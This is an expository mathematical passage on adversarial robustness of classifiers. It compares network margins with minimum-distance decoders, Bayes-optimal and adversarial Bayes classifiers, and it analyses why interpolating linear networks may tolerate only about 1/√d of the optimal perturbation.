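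Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, measure margins in the rescaled coordinates described earlier, where the noise has unit variance. The margin at a centre is half the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest other centre, or 2.06 in the example. It is measured in standard deviations of noise rather than in the units of the original measurements, so it is not comparable with a network's margin in pixels.

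Classes with different covariances have curved boundaries, and the formula no longer applies. For the earlier pair of classes with the same centre in 784 dimensions and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the boundary is a sphere of radius 29.3 around that centre. A typical input from the class with standard deviation 1 lies at radius 28, so its margin is only about 1.3. Measuring the margin at the centre would give 29.3, which greatly overstates the margin of typical inputs.

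### Margins at noisy inputs

Real inputs rarely coincide with a centre. If x = cᵢ + n with isotropic Gaussian noise and D is the distance between cᵢ and cⱼ, substituting into the first formula gives

signed distance to the boundary = D/2 + u·n,

where u is the unit vector from cⱼ to cᵢ. The component of the noise along u is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The signed distance is therefore normal with mean D/2 and standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of coordinates. It is negative when the noise has carried the input across the boundary, which happens with probability Φ(−D/(2σ)), the error rate found earlier. An attacker with radius ε succeeds whenever the signed distance is below ε, so the robust error for two equally likely classes is Φ(−(D/2 − ε)/σ). At D = 4 and σ = 1, it rises from 2.3% without an attacker to 15.9% at a radius of 1.

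Pang and colleagues prove the same result for σ = 1 and then take the absolute value, since a misclassified input also lies at some distance from the boundary. The mean of this absolute value is close to D/2 when the classes are well separated (2.02 at D = 4). At D = 1 it is 0.90, well above 0.5, partly because misclassified inputs now have positive margins. Voráček and Hein set the margin of a misclassified input to zero, which would give a mean of 0.70 at D = 1.

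With more than two classes, the noise affects the distance to every boundary, and the margin is the smallest of these distances. The average signed margin is therefore below half the distance to the nearest other centre.

### The margin of a random codebook

Gao and colleagues base their first comparison on a codebook of d random codewords in d dimensions, with each coordinate drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The difference between two codewords has independent coordinates with variance 2, so its squared length averages 2d. In high dimensions, a sum of many independent terms stays close to its average, so nearly all pairs are about √(2d) apart. The decoder's margin at a codeword is half that distance, or about √(d/2).

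For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the typical distance is 78.4 and half of it is 39.2. The codewords have a length of about 55, so an attacker has to add a perturbation about 70% as long as the codeword.

The margin depends on the closest of the 4.7 million pairs of codewords. For α below 1, Gao and colleagues show that a given pair's squared distance is less than α times the average with probability at most (αe^(1−α))^(d/2). They then sum this bound over all pairs. At α = 0.8, the sum is less than two in a billion, so the margin is almost certainly at least 35 at every codeword. An extreme-value estimate gives a margin of about 38 at a typical codeword and about 37 at the worst one. Because the bound shrinks exponentially with d, the number of codewords can grow exponentially with d while the margin stays proportional to √d.

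No other codebook could have a much larger margin. Pang and colleagues prove that L centres with squared lengths of at most C cannot all have margins above √(LC/(2(L − 1))). The margins reach this limit when all the centres are equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For 3,072 codewords of length √3072, the limit is 39.2.

### How much longer a random perturbation must be

The earlier factor of √d between random and worst-case perturbations is a rough guide, because the exact factor depends on how often the random perturbation must cross the boundary. The component of a random perturbation towards a boundary is roughly normal, and 1% of normal draws exceed 2.33 standard deviations. A random perturbation therefore needs a length of about m√d/2.33 to cross a boundary at distance m with probability 1%, which is 24 times the margin for d = 3,072. The bounds of Fawzi and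 Fawzi include a similar correction. For a failure probability of ε, a linear classifier tolerates random perturbations at least √d/√(2 ln(2/ε)) times as long as the worst-case one.

A decoder with many codewords has many boundaries, and a random perturbation has to miss all of them. In the random codebook, a perturbation of length t in a random direction v reaches the region of cⱼ or another rival once t v·(cⱼ − cᵢ) exceeds about d. For each rival, v·cⱼ is a standard normal draw, and the largest of M such draws is about √(2 ln M). The random perturbation that changes the output therefore has a length of about

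d / √(2 ln M).

With d = M = 3,072, this is about 770. The approximation for the largest draw is slightly too high at this size, and using the median instead gives about 870. A random perturbation must therefore be about 23 times as long as the worst-case one, whereas the factor √d alone would give 55. Gao and colleagues give the optimal classifier's tolerance as O(d) for random perturbations and O(√d) for worst-case ones, omitting the logarithm.

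Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a version of this result for any classifier with linear scores. Their guarantee weakens as the number of classes grows, and holding its confidence fixed introduces the same logarithm. They also consider an attacker who picks the worst perturbation in a random subspace of m dimensions. If m is large enough, the required length is close to √(d/m) times the margin. When m is 1% of d, for example, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the worst-case one.

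The gap also depends on the noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, find that for Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, scaled to an average squared length of 1, the factor is about ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖, where w is perpendicular to the boundary. The factor is √d for isotropic noise and about 1 when all the noise lies along w, in which case random noise does almost as much damage as an attacker.

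The boundary must also be nearly flat. In the example with the spherical boundary, the smallest perturbation that moves a typical input of the first class across the boundary has length 1.3. A random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre to the input, so it also moves the input outwards, and a length of about 8.8 is enough to cross. That is 6.5 times the margin, compared with 28 times for a flat boundary. For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues therefore require the curvature to be small compared with 1/(d × margin).

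### Bounds for neural networks

The margin also has an exact formula for a network whose outputs are linear functions of its input. If the outputs are fₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ and the predicted class is i, the margin is the smallest value of (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x))/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ over all j ≠ i. The minimum-distance decoder is the special case in which the weights are the codewords.

Most networks contain nonlinear steps, typically ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space, but the decision boundary nearest to an input may lie in a different region from the input itself. The DeepFool algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the output changes. Every perturbation it finds changes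 the output, so the perturbation's length is an upper bound on the margin. The method is greedy and may miss a shorter perturbation.

A weak attack can greatly overstate the margin. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool needed perturbations averaging 0.19% of the image's norm. The older fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, gave an estimate of 4.7%, about 25 times as large. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the second uses one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. But a robustness ratio based on the second number would still greatly overstate the network's robustness.

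A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation up to a given length changes the network's output. If it succeeds, that length is a lower bound on the margin. For example, if an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.5 that changes the output, and a verifier proves that none up to 0.2 does, the margin is between 0.2 and 0.5. Dividing both numbers by the decoder's exact margin gives a range for the robustness ratio. An attack alone can therefore show that a network is less robust than the decoder, but showing that it comes close requires verification.

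Closing the gap between the two bounds is intractable in general. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial perturbation within a given radius is NP-complete. Their proof builds networks that compute logical formulas, so that finding a perturbation means finding an input that makes the formula true. The complementary problem, certifying that no such perturbation exists, is coNP-complete. These are worst-case results, and networks trained on ordinary data may be easier to analyse.

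Marro and Lombardi also measured how closely attacks approximate the exact margin on networks small enough to solve, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks on more than 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image, and compared it with the output of an exact solver. When perturbations were measured by their largest coordinate, the attacks overestimated the margin by about 4% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. These errors are much smaller than the gaps of interest in comparisons with a decoder, which is encouraging. But the experiment took about 45,000 processor-core hours, and the comparison leaves out the 12% to 16% of cases in which the solver did not reach an optimal answer. This method cannot be used to check whether attacks are as accurate on large networks.

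Verification software can also produce wrong results. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 437 results from one tool, SobolBox, that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The organisers aim in the longer term to require a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists.

An upper bound on the network's margin can be enough for theoretical comparisons. Gao and colleagues derive one from the interpolation condition, the assumption that at each training point the network outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for all others.

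## Is the Bayes-optimal classifier also the most robust one?

The Bayes-optimal classifier is sometimes also the most robust one. For two equally likely Gaussian classes with the same isotropic noise, the nearest-centre rule has both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest robust error, provided that perturbations are Euclidean and shorter than half the distance between the centres. Outside this setting, the Bayes-optimal classifier can differ from the adversarial Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible robust error at a given radius ε. The adversarial Bayes classifier is also harder to find, because robust error at x depends on the outputs at all points within ε of x, whereas a Bayes-optimal classifier can choose the most probable class at each input separately.

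### Points without noise

If the data consist of the codewords alone, every classifier that labels them correctly has zero error and is therefore Bayes-optimal. For the codewords (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6), one such classifier outputs 2 at exactly (4, 0), 3 at exactly (0, 6) and 1 everywhere else. An arbitrarily small perturbation of (4, 0) or (0, 6) changes its output. A low error rate therefore does not single out the minimum-distance decoder.

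A classifier's margins at two differently labelled points a distance D apart sum to at most D, because otherwise the balls of constant output around the points would overlap. The two margins therefore cannot both exceed D/2.

Let D be the smallest distance between any two codewords with different labels. The decoder's margin is at least D/2 at every codeword, so no correct classifier has a larger minimum margin.

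Another classifier can still have a larger margin than the decoder at an individual codeword. The classifier that outputs 1 almost everywhere has a margin of 4 at c₁, twice the decoder's, but a margin of zero at c₂. Sometimes the margin at one codeword can be increased without reducing the others. The decoder's margins at the three codewords are 2, 2 and 3, but a classifier that outputs 3 within a distance of 4 from c₃, and otherwise agrees with the decoder, has margins of 2, 2 and 4. A network can therefore have a robustness ratio above 1 at a single input even when its smallest margin is no larger than the decoder's.

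The random codebook of Gao and colleagues leaves much less room for this, because nearly all its codewords are about equally far apart. At most one codeword can have a margin above half the largest distance in the codebook, because two such margins would add up to more than the distance between their codewords. For d = 3,072, half the largest distance is about 42, and the decoder's margin at a typical codeword is about 38.

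Maximising the smallest margin also doesn't guarantee the lowest robust error. Suppose the three codewords are equally likely and the attacker's radius is 2.5. The decoder fails at c₁ and c₂, so its robust error is two thirds. Moving the boundary between them slightly more than 0.5 to the right protects c₁ and lowers the robust error to one third. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move c₁ and c₂ to the same point. For two labels and finitely many equally likely points, Bhagoji and colleagues relate the lowest robust error to the problem of matching as many points as possible in pairs, where each point is used at most once and the attacker can move the two differently labelled points in a pair to the same place.

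### Two balanced Gaussian classes

Put the centres of two equally likely classes at μ and −μ, with isotropic Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The nearest-centre rule outputs the sign of μ·x. In this notation, the earlier formula for its robust error at radius ε becomes

Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)/σ).

To prove that no classifier does better, Bhagoji and colleagues use an attack that does not depend on the classifier. The attacker shifts every input from the class centred at μ by ε in the direction of −μ, and every input from the other class by ε in the opposite direction. The shifted classes are still Gaussian, but their centres are only 2(‖μ‖ − ε) apart. By the formula for ordinary error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve on them is Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)/σ). An attacker who adapts to the classifier can cause at least as much error, so this value is a lower bound on every classifier's robust error,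 and the nearest-centre rule attains it.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion from the geometry of the error regions. When an attacker can move inputs by ε, the region where a classifier is wrong about a class effectively expands by ε in every direction. Among all regions with the same probability under an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands (the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality).

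The shape of the error region can greatly affect robustness. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2.3% of a one-dimensional class with σ = 1. If the errors fill a single tail, an attacker with radius 1 raises the error to 15.9%. If they are split equally between the two tails, the error rises to about 20%. If they fill a narrow interval around the centre of the class, it rises to about 70%.

Dobriban and colleagues replace each class's error region with a half-space that has the same probability and a boundary perpendicular to μ. They then use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the most powerful statistical tests, to show that the two half-spaces together cover the whole space. Trimming any overlap can only reduce the errors and leaves a classifier with one flat boundary. So for every classifier, there is a linear classifier whose ordinary and robust errors are no larger. The argument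 works for any priors, so it also gives every achievable trade-off between the two kinds of error.

They also try to show that nearly optimal robust classifiers must be nearly linear. Their theorem covers one-dimensional data and regions made of sufficiently wide intervals. It bounds a classifier's distance from linearity by the gap between its robust error and the lowest possible ordinary error. Even the best robust classifier has such a gap, so the bound does not imply that a classifier with the lowest possible robust error is linear.

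All of this assumes that ε is below ‖μ‖. If ε is larger, an attacker can move a typical input of either class across the midpoint, and the most robust classifier is one that always gives the same answer. With ‖μ‖ = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 3, the nearest-centre rule has a robust error of 84%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier.

### Unequal priors

If one class is more common than the other, the Bayes-optimal boundary lies nearer to the centre of the rarer class. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the most robust boundary lies further still in the same direction. The attacker in effect brings the centres closer together by 2ε, so the shift from the midpoint changes from σ² ln(π₁/π₂)/D to

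σ² ln(π₁/π₂)/(D − 2ε).

As the classes become harder to tell apart, the priors count for more. In the earlier example, with centres at −2 and +2, σ = 1 and priors of 0.9 and 0.1, an attack radius of 1 doubles the shift:

| Rule | Boundary | Ordinary error | Robust error at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centre | 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.55 | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial Bayes | 1.10 | 1.9% | 7.0% |

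No classifier has both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest robust error here. An attacker can defeat the adversarial Bayes classifier on 54% of inputs from the rarer class, compared with 33% for the Bayes-optimal classifier. Its margin at the centre of that class is also smaller, at 0.90 compared with 1.45. Ranking the two classifiers by that margin would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by overall robust error.

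Unequal priors usually make classification easier, but at larger radii the adversarial Bayes classifier can lose enough ordinary accuracy to outweigh this benefit. In this example, its ordinary error is 2.3% with equal priors at any radius below 2, but 5.8% with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 at a radius of 1.5. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues derive the exact condition under which equal priors locally minimize this error. In one dimension, the condition holds when the radius is more than half the distance from a centre to the midpoint.

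### A third class

Adding a class can make the most robust classifier differ from the Bayes-optimal one, even when the priors are equal and the noise is isotropic. Suppose three equally likely classes have centres at −4, 0 and 4, with σ = 1. The nearest-centre rule has boundaries at −2 and 2. An alternative rule never outputs the middle class and has a single boundary at 0. Without an attacker, this alternative is much less accurate than the nearest-centre rule because it misclassifies every input from the middle class.

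At a radius of 1, the nearest-centre rule is still better, with a robust error of 21.2% compared with 33.4% for the alternative. But at a radius of 1.5 it is worse, with 41.1% compared with 33.7%. The order changes at a radius of about 1.33, well below half the distance between neighbouring centres. The middle class adds a lot of robust error because it has two boundaries, and each one also exposes an outer class to attack.

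Dobriban and colleagues find the best rule among those that cut the line into at most three intervals, one for each class in order. The middle interval must be either empty or more than 2ε wide. If it were narrower, the attacker could move every input out of it, and the extra boundary would not improve robustness. The optimum can therefore jump as the radius or the priors change. They do not prove that this rule is the best of all classifiers, but the example shows that the nearest-centre rule is not always the most robust.

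### Maximum-coordinate attacks

An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to ε can remove some differences between the centres completely. For two balanced classes with isotropic noise, the best attack moves each coordinate of the two centres together by ε, or until they meet. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the adversarial Bayes classifier is the nearest-centre rule for these shifted centres. Each coordinate μᵢ becomes

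sign(μᵢ) max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0),

and the robust error is Φ(−L/σ), where L is the Euclidean length of the shrunken vector. Coordinates with |μᵢ| below ε drop out of the rule.

Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, in *Adversarially Robust Classification Based on GLRT*, consider an example with ten coordinates. The centres are ±(2, 0.5, …, 0.5), σ is 0.5 and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1. Without an attacker, the nearest-centre rule gets about three inputs in ten million wrong. The attack raises its error to 58%, because the changes to the nine weaker coordinates add up. The adversarial Bayes classifier uses only the first coordinate. Without an attacker, it makes about a hundred times as many errors, three in a hundred thousand, but its error under attack is only 2.3%.

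The lowest possible robust error also depends on how the difference between the classes is spread over the coordinates. Dan and colleagues compare two tasks with σ = 1 and a lowest ordinary error of about one in a billion. In the first, the centres differ equally in all d coordinates, with μᵢ = 6/√d. In the second, they differ only in the first coordinate, where μ₁ = 6. If the attacker may change each coordinate by 6/√d, they can make the centres coincide in the first task, and no classifier can do better than guessing. In the second task, with 784 coordinates, the lowest robust error is only about four in a billion.

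A classifier designed for a strong attack can make more errors than necessary when the real attack is weaker. In another example from Puranik and colleagues, σ is 1 and the classifier has to withstand changes of 1. Two of μ's twenty coordinates are 1.1 and the rest are 0.9. The adversarial Bayes classifier uses only the two larger coordinates and misclassifies 6% of unperturbed inputs, compared with 0.002% for the nearest-centre rule.

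They propose a modified minimum-distance rule as an alternative. It subtracts each centre from the input, moves every coordinate of the difference towards zero by up to ε, and chooses the centre with the shortest remaining difference. Only the part of a difference that a perturbation could not have caused counts against a centre. Because this rule shrinks the differences rather than the centres, it can still use the eighteen smaller coordinates, and it does better than the adversarial Bayes classifier when the attack is weak. Under the strongest attack, its performance approaches the optimum when the noise is small. It also works with many classes and any priors, for which the optimal rule is often unknown.

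Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for balanced classes whose noise is independent between coordinates, the Bayes-optimal classifier can still be optimal against maximum-coordinate attacks only if all the non-zero coordinates of μ have the same absolute value and that value is at least ε. They consider this kind of symmetry unimaginable in practice. Without it, the robust optimum has lower ordinary accuracy, but for small radii the loss is at most proportional to ε².

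### Noise that differs between directions

When the noise is much weaker in some directions than in others, the Bayes-optimal classifier and the most robust one can differ even for short Euclidean perturbations. Suppose two equally likely classes have centres at ±(1, 0.1), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The centres are 2 apart in the first coordinate, which is 4 standard deviations, and 0.2 apart in the second, which is 20 standard deviations.

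The Bayes-optimal classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ = (4, 1000), so it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. It misclassifies about one input in 10²⁴, but its margin at a centre is only 0.104. The nearest-centre rule has weights (1, 0.1) and relies mainly on the first coordinate. It misclassifies 2.2% of inputs, but its margin at a centre is 1.005.

Neither is the adversarial Bayes classifier at a radius of 0.104. The theorem that Dan and colleagues restate from Bhagoji and colleagues shows how to find it. The attacker chooses the perturbation z, of length at most ε, that minimises the Mahalanobis length of μ − z. The optimal weights are then Σ⁻¹(μ − z). For Euclidean perturbations, solving this problem gives weights proportional to

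(I + λΣ)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ decreases from infinity to zero as the radius grows from zero to ‖μ‖. When λ is very large, the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, as in the Bayes-optimal classifier. When λ is zero, they equal μ, as in the nearest-centre rule. The adversarial Bayes classifier thus moves from one rule to the other as the attacker becomes stronger.

The three rules compare as follows:

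| Rule | Second weight ÷ first | Ordinary error | Margin at a centre | Robust error at 0.104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 250 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.104 | 50% |
| Adversarial Bayes for 0.104 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.41 | 2.6% |
| Nearest centre | 0.1 | 2.2% | 1.005 | 3.5% |

The larger margin of the nearest-centre rule does not help against a sufficiently weak attacker. At a radius of 0.05, the rule has a robust error of 2.7%, compared with about 0.000006% for the Bayes-optimal classifier. The nearest-centre rule has the lower robust error only above a radius of about 0.085. At a radius of 0.5, it is almost optimal, with a robust error of 15.5% compared with a minimum of 15.4%.

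The second coordinate is what Bhagoji and colleagues call a non-robust feature, one that helps classification but can be erased by an attacker. They attribute such features to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the one that describes the noise. If the attacker's limit were a Mahalanobis length instead of a Euclidean one, a change to the second coordinate would count fifty times as much toward the limit as an equal change to the first. The Bayes-optimal classifier would then be the most robust at every radius for which classification is possible.

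In this example, very high accuracy requires a small margin. A network that reproduced the Bayes-optimal classifier would have a robustness ratio of only about 0.1 relative to the nearest-centre rule. The network would already be making as few errors as possible, so the low ratio would not be evidence of poor training.

### What happens as the radius shrinks

At a radius of zero, robust error is ordinary error, so the two kinds of optimal classifier might be expected to converge as ε shrinks. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, prove that they do, under regularity conditions on the data. They build on a formula that writes robust error as

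ordinary error + ε × perimeter.

The perimeter here is the amount of correctly classified data within ε of the boundary, divided by ε. For small ε, it is close to the boundary's length or area, weighted by the density of the data there. An attacker therefore adds more error when the boundary is long and passes through dense data, and the added error goes to zero as ε does.

Earlier results showed that the total volume on which the two classifiers disagree goes to zero, but the robust classifier could still have small islands or thin spikes far from the Bayes-optimal boundary. Morris and Murray prove convergence in Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of one set to the nearest point of the other. A distant island would keep this distance large however small its volume, so their theorem rules out such islands in the limit.

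Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, analyzes two classes in one dimension. The Bayes-optimal boundary lies where the classes' densities, weighted by their priors, are equal. At a boundary of the adversarial Bayes classifier, one class's weighted density at a distance ε to the left must equal the other's at a distance ε to the right. In several of her examples, the robust boundary is within ε of the Bayes-optimal one, which limits the loss of ordinary accuracy.

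But this is not a general rule. Suppose two equally likely classes are both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The Bayes-optimal classifier assigns inputs between −1.36 and 1.36 to the narrower class. By Frank's formula, the robust boundaries for a radius of 0.5 are −2.35 and 2.35, each farther from 0 than the Bayes-optimal boundary by almost twice the radius. Moving the boundaries there lowers the robust error from 51.9% to 45.5%. Under this attack, the Bayes-optimal classifier does worse than a classifier that always outputs the same class, which is wrong half the time.

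Several classifiers can also have the lowest robust error. Frank describes data spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the right-hand class has a probability of 1/4 at every input up to 0 and 3/4 at every input above it. For any radius ε up to 1/3, every boundary between −ε and ε gives the lowest possible robust error. But their ordinary errors differ. At a radius of 0.3, the ordinary error is 25% for a boundary at 0 and 32.5% for one at 0.3, so choosing the boundary at 0 avoids any loss of accuracy. The margin at a given input also depends on the boundary, so "the margin of the adversarial Bayes classifier" may not be a single number.

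We cannot tell from convergence as ε shrinks which radii are small enough for a particular task. In the example with centres at ±(1, 0.1), the second weight of the adversarial Bayes classifier is 225 times the first at a radius of 0.01 and 125 times at 0.05, so at both radii its boundary is almost parallel to the Bayes-optimal one. At 0.15, the ratio is only 0.9. The change happens around 0.1, where the attacker can first erase the difference between the centres in the second coordinate.

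### Choosing a reference

For two balanced classes with isotropic noise, the nearest-centre rule is Bayes-optimal, has the lowest robust error at every Euclidean radius below ‖μ‖, and maximizes the smallest distance from a class centre to the decision boundary. In other settings, these criteria can favour different classifiers, so the benchmark has to be the classifier that is optimal for the criterion being measured.

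Comparing a network with the Bayes-optimal classifier shows whether the network is more fragile than its accuracy requires. If both have nearly the same ordinary error and similarly small margins, the data distribution causes the fragility. If the network's margins are much smaller than the Bayes-optimal classifier's, a more robust classifier with at least the same accuracy exists, and training did not produce it.

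A developer who wants to know how much protection is possible against a particular attacker needs the adversarial Bayes classifier for that attacker's norm and radius. Robust error is a better basis for comparison than the margin at a single input, because several optimal classifiers may have different margins there. The adversarial Bayes classifier's ordinary error also matters, because it shows how much accuracy the developer gives up for that protection.

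The largest-margin rule is the natural reference for noise-free codewords, where every correct classifier has zero ordinary error. With noisy data, its margin is a fair target only if its error rate is also acceptable. In the example with unequal noise, a classifier that matched the nearest-centre rule's margin of 1.005 at both centres would have to share that rule's boundary near the midpoint, and would be unable to use most of the information in the second coordinate.

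## Why might a network tolerate only 1/√d of what the optimal decoder tolerates?

Two codewords in d dimensions usually differ in every direction, and the minimum-distance decoder uses the whole difference. Gao and colleagues argue that a neural network often uses only a small part of it, sometimes a single direction. An attacker then has to overcome only that part. If the difference is spread evenly over all directions, one direction contains about 1/√d of its length.

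### The compression hypothesis

The idea comes from the communication model of Xie and colleagues, who assume that a classifier first reduces its N input coordinates to M numbers, with M much smaller than N, and then chooses a label from those numbers alone. Their reason is that much of an input is irrelevant to its label. A speech recogniser, for example, should produce the same text for a high voice and a low one, so it has to discard pitch. They also point out that a typical MNIST classifier turns 784 pixels into ten scores. *Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the paper, calls this reduction feature compression.

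Xie and colleagues work out the consequences for a random linear compression z = Ay, where A is an M × N matrix of independent standard normal entries. Suppose an attacker wants the input x to look like a codeword t with a different label. The attacker needs to add only the part of t − x that lies in the M-dimensional subspace spanned by A's rows, because A maps the rest to zero. The changed input then compresses to the same M numbers as t. Because the subspace is random, the squared length of this part is on average M/N of the squared length of t − x, so the attack needs only about √(M/N) of the distance to t. With N = 784 and M = 10, this is 11%.

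Random noise does much less damage. The compression shrinks a random perturbation and the distance between x and t by the same factor, √(M/N), so if the codewords are nearly free of noise, the classifier can tolerate random perturbations almost as long as that distance. This would explain how a network can be accurate in heavy noise and still fail under a small attack.

They also propose a defence in which a second program takes the classifier's label, finds the nearest codeword with that label, and checks whether it is implausibly far from the input. Because this check uses all N coordinates, it detects any successful attack that is shorter than the distance from x to the nearest codeword with the attacker's label, minus an allowance for noise. But it needs a good generative model of every class.

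Compression alone does not make a classifier fragile. The minimum-distance decoder for ten centres also needs only nine numbers from each image, but it keeps its full margin because its nine-dimensional subspace contains every difference between the centres. Xie and colleagues get their result from a random subspace chosen independently of the codewords. To explain why real networks are fragile, one has to show that training leads them to a poor subspace, as Gao and colleagues try to do for specific networks and data.

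### A linear network with exact outputs

Their Theorem 1 uses the random codebook described earlier, with d points in d dimensions, independent standard normal coordinates and one point per class. The network satisfies the interpolation condition, so at the point xᵢ its i-th output is 1 and its other outputs are 0. The formal set-up includes biases and an activation function, but the proof omits both and treats the network as a single matrix W, the product of its layers, which maps an input x to the scores Wx.

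If X is the matrix whose columns are the data points, the interpolation condition is WX = I. The only solution is W = X⁻¹, so the data determine the network completely.

The points x₁ = (6, 0) and x₂ = (2, 1) show how this can shrink the margin. For an input (u, v), the second score equals v, because it must be 0 at (6, 0) and so cannot depend on u. The first score is u/6 − v/3. The scores are equal on the line u = 8v, which passes 0.74 from each point. The points are 4.12 apart, so the decoder's margin is 2.06 and the network's robustness ratio is 0.36. The points differ by 4 horizontally and only 1 vertically, yet the network relies mainly on the vertical difference.

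With d data points in d dimensions, the score for class i must be zero at the d − 1 points other than xᵢ. Those points span d − 1 dimensions, so the weights for class i must lie along the one direction perpendicular to them all, and the score depends only on the input's component in that direction. For xᵢ, the size of this component is the absolute value of a standard normal draw, with a median of 0.67, while the length of xᵢ is about √d.

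Gao and colleagues construct an attack with the QR decomposition, which writes X as a product QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, and R has zeros below its diagonal. The columns of Q serve as a new set of axes. The first axis points along x₁, the second along the part of x₂ that is perpendicular to x₁, and so on. On the last two axes, the final two data points have the coordinates

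x_{d−1}: (R_{d−1,d−1}, 0)

x_d: (R_{d−1,d}, R_{d,d}).

The inverse of R also has zeros below its diagonal, so the scores for classes d − 1 and d depend only on the last two coordinates. The attacker starts at x_d and replaces only those two coordinates with the corresponding ones from x_{d−1}. The score for class d falls from 1 to 0, and the score for class d − 1 rises from 0 to 1.

The squared length of this perturbation is

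(R_{d−1,d−1} − R_{d−1,d})² + R_{d,d}².

Here R_{d−1,d} is a standard normal draw, R_{d,d} is the absolute value of another, and the square of R_{d−1,d−1} is the sum of two squared standard normal draws. The squared length therefore averages 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for every d. A perturbation of length about 2 is enough to fool the network, while the decoder's margin grows like √(d/2).

Half of that perturbation already makes the two scores equal, and a symmetry argument gives the exact distance to the boundary. The difference between the scores for classes i and j is zero at the other d − 2 points, at the origin and at the midpoint between xᵢ and xⱼ. The boundary passes through all of these, which leaves only one direction perpendicular to it. In that direction, xᵢ and xⱼ are √2|Z| apart, where Z is a standard normal draw, while their full distance is about √(2d). Halving both gives a distance to the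 boundary of

|Z|/√2 for the network and √(d/2) for the decoder.

The ratio of the network's distance to the decoder's is |Z|/√d. For d = 3,072, the typical distances are 0.48 for the network and 39 for the decoder. The attacker can also choose the rival class with the nearest boundary, which reduces the network's margin further.

Gao and colleagues estimate that the network tolerates random perturbations with length proportional to √d. Therefore, like the decoder, it is about √d times as robust to random noise as to an attack.

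### What the interpolation condition costs

The following calculations, which are not from the paper, address how much of this gap is due to the network and how much to the interpolation condition. The minimum-distance decoder is a linear layer with weights cᵢ and biases −‖cᵢ‖²/2, so the loss in Theorem 1 must come from the interpolation condition rather than from linearity.

The decoder nearly satisfies the condition. Dividing its scores by d and adding 1/2 does not change any output. For d = 3,072, the score for the right class is then within about 0.01 of 1 at a typical codeword, and the other scores are typically within about 0.02 of 0. Eliminating these small errors reduces the distance to a typical boundary from 39 to 0.48, because the network needs very large weights to cancel thousands of small overlaps between codewords simultaneously.

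The cost depends on how many points the network has to fit. If the codewords were exactly perpendicular and equally long, the decoder would satisfy the condition and lose nothing. With n random codewords in d dimensions, the weights for a pair of classes can use d − n + 1 directions instead of one. For the smallest weights that satisfy the condition, the robustness ratio relative to a typical rival is about √((d − n + 1)/d). With d = 3,072, this gives:

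| Number of classes | Usable directions | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,063 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2,073 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 1,073 | 0.59 |
| 3,000 | 73 | 0.15 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.02 |

The factor of 1/√d appears only when there are almost as many classes as coordinates. Image datasets usually have far fewer classes than coordinates, but many training images per class. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so a linear network generally cannot produce exact outputs on all of them. Adding biases in the last row of the table would help very little, because it gives each pair of classes at most one more direction.

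A nonlinear network can satisfy the condition without losing its margin. For example, it can pass each rescaled decoder score through a ramp that is 0 below 0.2, 1 above 0.8 and linear in between, which takes only two ReLU units per class. The outputs at every codeword are then exactly 1 and 0, but the boundaries stay essentially where the decoder puts them. The conclusion of Theorem 1 therefore fails for ReLU networks with biases, even though its formal set-up appears to include them.

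Ordinary training is also unlikely to lead to the interpolation condition. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. The network computes these probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With 3,072 classes, a score of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others gives the right class a probability of only 0.09%, so training would continue. Gao and colleagues note that any positive number can replace the 1, and a large enough number would solve this problem. But a large lead over the other scores is enough to make cross-entropy small, whether or not those scores are equal.

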